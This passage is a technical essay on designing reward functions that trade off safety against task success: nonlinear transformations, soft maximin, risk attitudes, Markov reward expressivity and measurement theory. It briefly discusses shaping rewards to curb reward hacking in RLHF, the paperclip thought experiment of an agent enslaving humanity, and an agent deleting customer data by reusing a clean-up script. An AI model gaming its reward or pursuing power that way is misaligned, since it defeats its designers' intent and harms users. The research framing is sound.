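Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed their curve from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how the value of a good changes with its quantity. More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less, and the first crumbs are enormously valuable to someone starving. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness reward r becomes

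ln(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise.

The combined score is the transformed harmlessness reward plus the unchanged helpfulness reward. Under the plain sum, a response with harmlessness −3 and helpfulness 4 ties with one that scores 0.5 on both, since each totals 1. After the transformation, the first response scores −2 and the second scores 0.91.

Below the threshold, however, the formula is a straight line, so harmlessness counts double but doesn't bring the enormous gains of the starving person example. If the first response's helpfulness rises from 4 to 8, it wins again, with a total of 2. Using the transformation therefore means assuming that enough helpfulness makes up for any harm at a fixed rate, and a steeper line would only change that rate.

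They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, and had a larger model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), the workshop version of the paper, also removes each part of the curve in turn. These are approximate shares of wins, ties and losses against the plain sum:

| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
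|---|---|---|
| Doubled below 0, flattened above | 34 / 55 / 11 | 42 / 19 / 39 |
| Flattened above 0 only | 16 / 82 / 2 | 4 / 45 / 51 |
| Doubled below 0 only | 31 / 52 / 17 | 50 / 16 / 34 |

The paper's headline 75% win rate on harmlessness excludes ties. Doubling without flattening did about as well overall, with somewhat less harmlessness and more helpfulness. In the middle row, helpfulness collapsed as the model began dodging questions. This is odd because flattening makes extra harmlessness count for less, which should make the model more helpful. The collapse looks more like a training problem than the effect of a different preference.

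The only plain sum in these comparisons weights the two rewards equally. Wang and colleagues searched for the best weight before comparing. Without such a search, it is hard to know whether the bend did anything that doubling the weight on harmlessness everywhere would not. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, which Wang and colleagues found harmful with their own curve.

### Soft maximin

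A designer who cares most about whichever score is lower can use

−exp(−kx) − exp(−ky).

The lower score dominates this sum, and more so as k grows. When scores are whole numbers and k is above 0.69, the sum ranks outcomes by their lower score and uses the higher score only to break ties. This is still an additive scale, but strict maximin, which ranks outcomes by the lower score alone, is not. If no task score is below the lowest safety score, strict maximin ties all runs with that safety score regardless of task performance, so it acts as a gate.

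Unlike a plain sum, soft maximin assumes that a safety score can meaningfully be lower than a task score. Adding 1 to every task score doesn't change a plain sum's ranking, but in soft maximin it multiplies the task term by exp(−k), which changes that term's weight. The designer therefore needs a defensible zero for each score, such as the lowest level she finds acceptable. Soft maximin also treats the two scores alike, so a useless run can again rank below a dangerous one.

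### The price under chance

All these curves also change which risks the agent takes. In the product table, the product and the sum of the logarithms rank all nine certain outcomes identically, but they lead to different choices between a certain (s1, t1) and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. An agent trained on the product takes the gamble if the worst outcome has less than a 76% chance, while an agent trained on the sum of the logarithms takes it only if that chance is below 30%.

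A designer can't always fix this by rescaling the two scores again. When the levels are finely graded, the ranking of risk-free outcomes already determines both scoring curves, except for their common unit and the zero point of each. To change the agent's attitude to risk without changing that ranking, she has to apply another function to the total, and unless that function is a straight line, the result is no longer a sum of separate scores.

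The problem is worse with a gate that can set the reward to zero. Under the safe-completion gate that Yuan and colleagues used at OpenAI, a model that commits a severe violation loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned. Suppose a refusal with useful alternatives earns 0.6 and a full answer earns 1 if it turns out safe. The full answer then has the higher average reward whenever the chance of a severe violation is below 40%. Zero has no logarithm, so taking logarithms requires replacing it with a small positive floor, and the choice of floor sets the penalty for a violation. A floor of 10⁻³ lowers the 40% limit to 7.4%, and a floor of 10⁻⁹ lowers it to 2.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take a floor of about 10⁻²²².

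The Inada-inspired curve has the same side effect. Its slope falls as harmlessness rises, which makes an agent risk-averse, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain. Given a choice between a guaranteed harmlessness reward of 0 and a gamble that yields either 2 or −2, the agent gambles only if the chance of −2 is below 22%, compared with 50% under the plain sum. A designer may welcome that caution, but if she chose the curve to get the trade-off between harm and helpfulness right, the 22% threshold is a by-product of that choice.

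It also matters whether the scores are transformed before or after averaging. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to choosing among runs that score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), valued by the sum of the two scores' logarithms. Taking the logarithms for each run and then averaging makes (4, 4) the best choice. If the scores are averaged first, an even mixture of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is best because it averages (5, 5), though neither of those runs is balanced.

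The shape of the transformation can matter even when there is only one score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a single reward, transformed in several ways. Another language model compared its answers with those of the starting model, correcting for length. The trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with the raw reward, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid, and 70.8% with a plain sigmoid of the reward minus a reference, although all three rank the responses to any one prompt in the same order.

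Such rewards differ partly in how they treat risk. A response with an even chance of scoring 0.9 or 0.2 on the sigmoid has a higher expected reward than one certain to score 0.5, but a lower one after taking logarithms. Fu and colleagues point instead to errors in the reward model at very high scores and to unstable training. The plain sigmoid's advantage over the raw reward was smaller with an algorithm that doesn't have to learn to predict future rewards, which supports the explanation based on unstable training.

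## Must a reward measure preferences at all?

A designer could reject the demand for an additive scale. On her view, a reward is a training device, like a treat for a dog. It has to produce acceptable behaviour in the environment where the agent will work, but its numbers need not measure anything.

In a known environment, a designer can write a reward that is maximized by any deterministic policy she chooses, meaning one that picks a definite action in each state. She gives the agent 0 whenever it takes that policy's action and −1 whenever it takes any other. The chosen policy totals 0, the highest possible total, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches totals less. She can do this without using preferences or an exchange rate between safety and task success.

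*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the task the designer has in mind from the signal that will get the agent to do it, and treats reward only as the signal. But to write the reward above, the designer must already know the right action in every state. That leaves the agent little to work out, which is why *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* objects to defining goals as behaviour. It instead defines them as preferences over histories, without reference to any environment.

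### Sets of acceptable policies

The designer can leave the agent more to work out by accepting several policies. Abel and colleagues showed that there isn't always a Markov reward that makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state.

Suppose an agent visits server A and then server B, and can either patch each one, which takes it offline, or leave it running. The designer wants exactly one server patched:

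| | Leave B | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Patch A | acceptable | unacceptable |

A Markov reward scores the choices at A and B separately, so it is an additive scale with the two servers as its attributes. The two acceptable policies together contain each of the four choices once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total reward. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

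In another example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. No Markov reward ranks those four policies above all the others. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share that did fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

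A designer who sees reward as a training device can simply pick one acceptable policy, such as patching A and leaving B, and reward that. The impossibility matters only if she wants the agent to choose, perhaps because she can't predict which server will be easier to patch.

When a suitable reward exists, a linear programme finds it. The programme only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. A series of single-state improvements can turn any worse policy into an optimal one, and that series must include one of these neighbouring policies. So if the acceptable policies yield more reward than their neighbours, they yield more than every other policy.

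Abel and colleagues tried such a reward on a grid with a goal and a fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them using the computed reward, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire produced slightly different behaviour. This supports the training-device view, although the reward was computed from a list of the acceptable policies.

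*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards can describe sets of acceptable policies that one reward cannot. A policy is acceptable if its total on each reward reaches that reward's minimum. In the server example, each patch could add 1 to a security score and subtract 1 from an availability score, with minimums of 1 for security and −1 for availability. Patching neither server gives (0, 0) and fails on security. Patching both gives (2, −2) and fails on availability. Patching either one alone gives (1, −1) and passes.

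Miura proves that rewards with minimums can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. If we plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the deterministic policies are corners of the resulting shape. A straight cut can therefore remove any unacceptable policy without removing an acceptable one, and each cut corresponds to a reward and the minimum a policy must earn on it.

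The proof may need one reward for every unacceptable policy, and an environment with only ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies. Random policies that the designer never considered can also meet the minimums. An agent that flips a coin at each server averages (1, −1), which meets them, but in half its runs it patches both servers or neither.

### New environments and imperfect agents

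A reward that copies a policy favours the same actions in a new environment, even if they have different effects there. Suppose the coding agent learned to run a repository's clean-up script before finishing. If a script with the same name deletes customer data in another repository, the reward still favours running it.

Rewarding results instead of actions can fail too. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. An agent that does this settles in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so no single reward for being in a state works in both. A reward for the actions would work here, but only because the designer wants the same actions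 despite their different results.

Even a reward with the right form can have a weight that the original environment doesn't test. Recall the agent whose careful policy has a 1% chance of a violation and a task value of 6. Any penalty between 40 and 600 made that policy the best of the three available. Now add a policy with a 3% chance of a violation and a task value of 8:

| Penalty | Careful policy | New policy | Agent picks |
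|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 6.5 | New |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | Careful |
| 500 | 1 | −7 | Careful |

All three penalties trained the same behaviour before, so the designer can't use that behaviour to choose among them. She needs to know how much task success she would give up to avoid a violation.

The same question arises with imperfect agents, even if the environment never changes. Training with a reward of −1 for every departure from the chosen policy would rank an agent that leaks customer passwords once above an agent that makes two unnecessary file reads, although the perfect agent would still rank first. The designer can fix this by increasing the penalty for a leak, and the chosen policy stays optimal as long as every penalty is positive. But to set the sizes of the penalties, she has to judge how bad each mistake is compared with the others, and those judgements are preferences. Shakerinava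 and colleagues name both points as advantages of deriving rewards from preferences: the reward doesn't depend on how the environment works, and it compares suboptimal policies reliably.

### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to store them and memory to find them again. The paper distinguishes this proposal from the reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent all goals.

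Silver and colleagues' best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward until the game ended. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack with defence. Earlier researchers had given such skills separate objectives and struggled to combine them. Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may matter little for intelligence. In a rich enough world, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

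Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, find that prospect alarming. They compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity to make more. If many rewards produce equally capable agents, knowing how capable an agent is doesn't help a designer choose a safe reward.

Silver and colleagues also treat learning with several objectives as a special case of learning with one reward, while Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with length one. But an agent with several rewards still has to choose, and if its choices among finitely many options follow a complete and transitive ranking, one number per option can reproduce them. Vamplew and colleagues give lexicographic utility as an example that no scalar can represent, but this is only a problem when the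 objectives have continuous levels or the outcomes involve chance.

Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent should learn safety and task values separately because priorities can change. With a penalty of 200, the careful policy totals 4, and so does a policy that never causes a violation and has a task value of 4. If the company doubles the penalty, the careful policy falls to 2 and the other stays at 4. An agent that learned only the totals can't tell which one will change, but an agent that learned the two values separately can recalculate immediately. Vamplew and colleagues add that separate values help people see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Separate values could also help an agent notice an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory, and ask a person or shut down.

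These are good reasons to keep the scores separate during learning, but the agent can still add them when it chooses an action, as it did under the VADAR method.

The biological evidence is less convincing. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry, so the exchange rate between food and other goods depends on the situation. Fixed weights can't represent this dependence, but a single reward that depends on hunger could. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution produced hunger and thirst, but they think designing several rewards directly is more practical.

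*Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post with nearly the same title, gives a clearer case for separate signals. Its example is the design of a songbird's brain. Rewarding good singing teaches the bird to sing well, but the bird also decides how to divide its time between practising and foraging. If the same reward governs that decision too, the bird earns reward for singing when it should be looking for food.

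Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. Expressing a goal as a reward requires completeness, which means that any two experiences must be ranked or judged equally good, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

Completeness alone rules out only incomparability. The common unit comes from averaging over lotteries, which also requires continuity and lottery independence. Reinforcement learning does average, so the conclusion holds for ordinary rewards that are meant to represent the designer's values. If the reward is only a training device, the designer may give two incomparable outcomes any numbers that produce acceptable behaviour. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they give up by using a reward and to consider alternatives such as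 constraints and goals stated in logic, but they don't ask researchers to abandon reward.

### Doubts about the measurement theory

A designer who wants her reward to measure something might still doubt the theory of when it can. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that whether an attribute comes in amounts is a question of fact. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the practical task of estimating its amount. He thinks psychologists adopted a definition of measurement that draws attention away from the scientific task. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008), he notes that Spearman published his measurements of general intelligence in 1904, three years after Hölder had set out what makes an attribute quantitative.

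Michell's criticism extends to statistical models of test answers. Michell (2004) argues that their claims to measure anything rest entirely on an assumption about how errors are distributed. The Bradley–Terry model makes a similar assumption by using the logistic curve to turn shares of evaluators into score gaps. A designer could use the normal curve instead:

| Share who prefer the better response | Gap, logistic curve | Gap, normal curve |
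|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 95.3% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The table sets the first gap to 1 under both curves. The curves rank the responses in the same order but differ on how much better one is than another. Data can help choose between the curves, though not easily, because their predictions can be close. If 73.1% prefer a to b and 73.1% prefer b to c, the logistic curve predicts that 88% prefer a to c, and the normal curve predicts 89%.

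Michell's doubt therefore affects claims about the spacing of reward scores and any weight that depends on that spacing. It doesn't weaken a finding that preferences violate double cancellation, since no sum fits those preferences, whatever safety and task success are. Michell thinks conjoint measurement is the right test. In a review of his work, the statistician Cosma Shalizi discusses Spearman's theory that a test score is the sum of general ability and ability in the subject. Shalizi quotes Michell's point that conjoint measurement applies directly to any theory of this form and shows how such a theory could be wrong.

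Jonathan Barzilai raises a more radical objection. As Wolfert (2026) restates it in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, the classical theory doesn't identify the conditions for adding preference scores. On this view, only differences between scores, and ratios of those differences, have meaning. Wolfert requires commensurate units and a shared zero across criteria, and concludes that the only valid total is a weighted sum of z-scores. Computing a z-score means subtracting the average and then dividing by the standard deviation, the same rescaling that Liu, Dong and colleagues applied to groups of answers.

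The objection is valid when a reward adds two interval scales that were built separately, as 0.6 times one score plus 0.4 times another may do. An additive scale derived from trade-offs already has a common unit and needs no shared zero, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Z-scores aren't a stable unit of preference. Wolfert ranks four designs by functionality, footprint and costs, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The third design scores −0.39 and the fourth −0.44, so the third ranks higher. If we delete the first design and recalculate, the fourth scores 0.11 higher than the third, although neither design has changed. Deleting a design changes the standard deviations, which changes how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another.

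In *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, Heilmann takes a more modest view of the theory, reading it as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent comparisons. The comparisons can be hypothetical and the objects idealised. This reading avoids critics' complaint that the theory neglects measurement error and the construction of instruments. The theorems then allow what he calls "backwards engineering", which means starting from numbers already in use and asking what comparisons would justify them. Economists, for example, used discount rates for decades before Koopmans gave them axioms in 1960.

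On this reading, the theorems in earlier sections still hold, but they are conditional. A designer who already uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can learn from them what she would have to prefer for those weights to be right. They are not evidence that she or her evaluators have such preferences. To get that evidence, she needs comparisons from people and a way to handle their errors, which again raises Michell's questions about error distributions.
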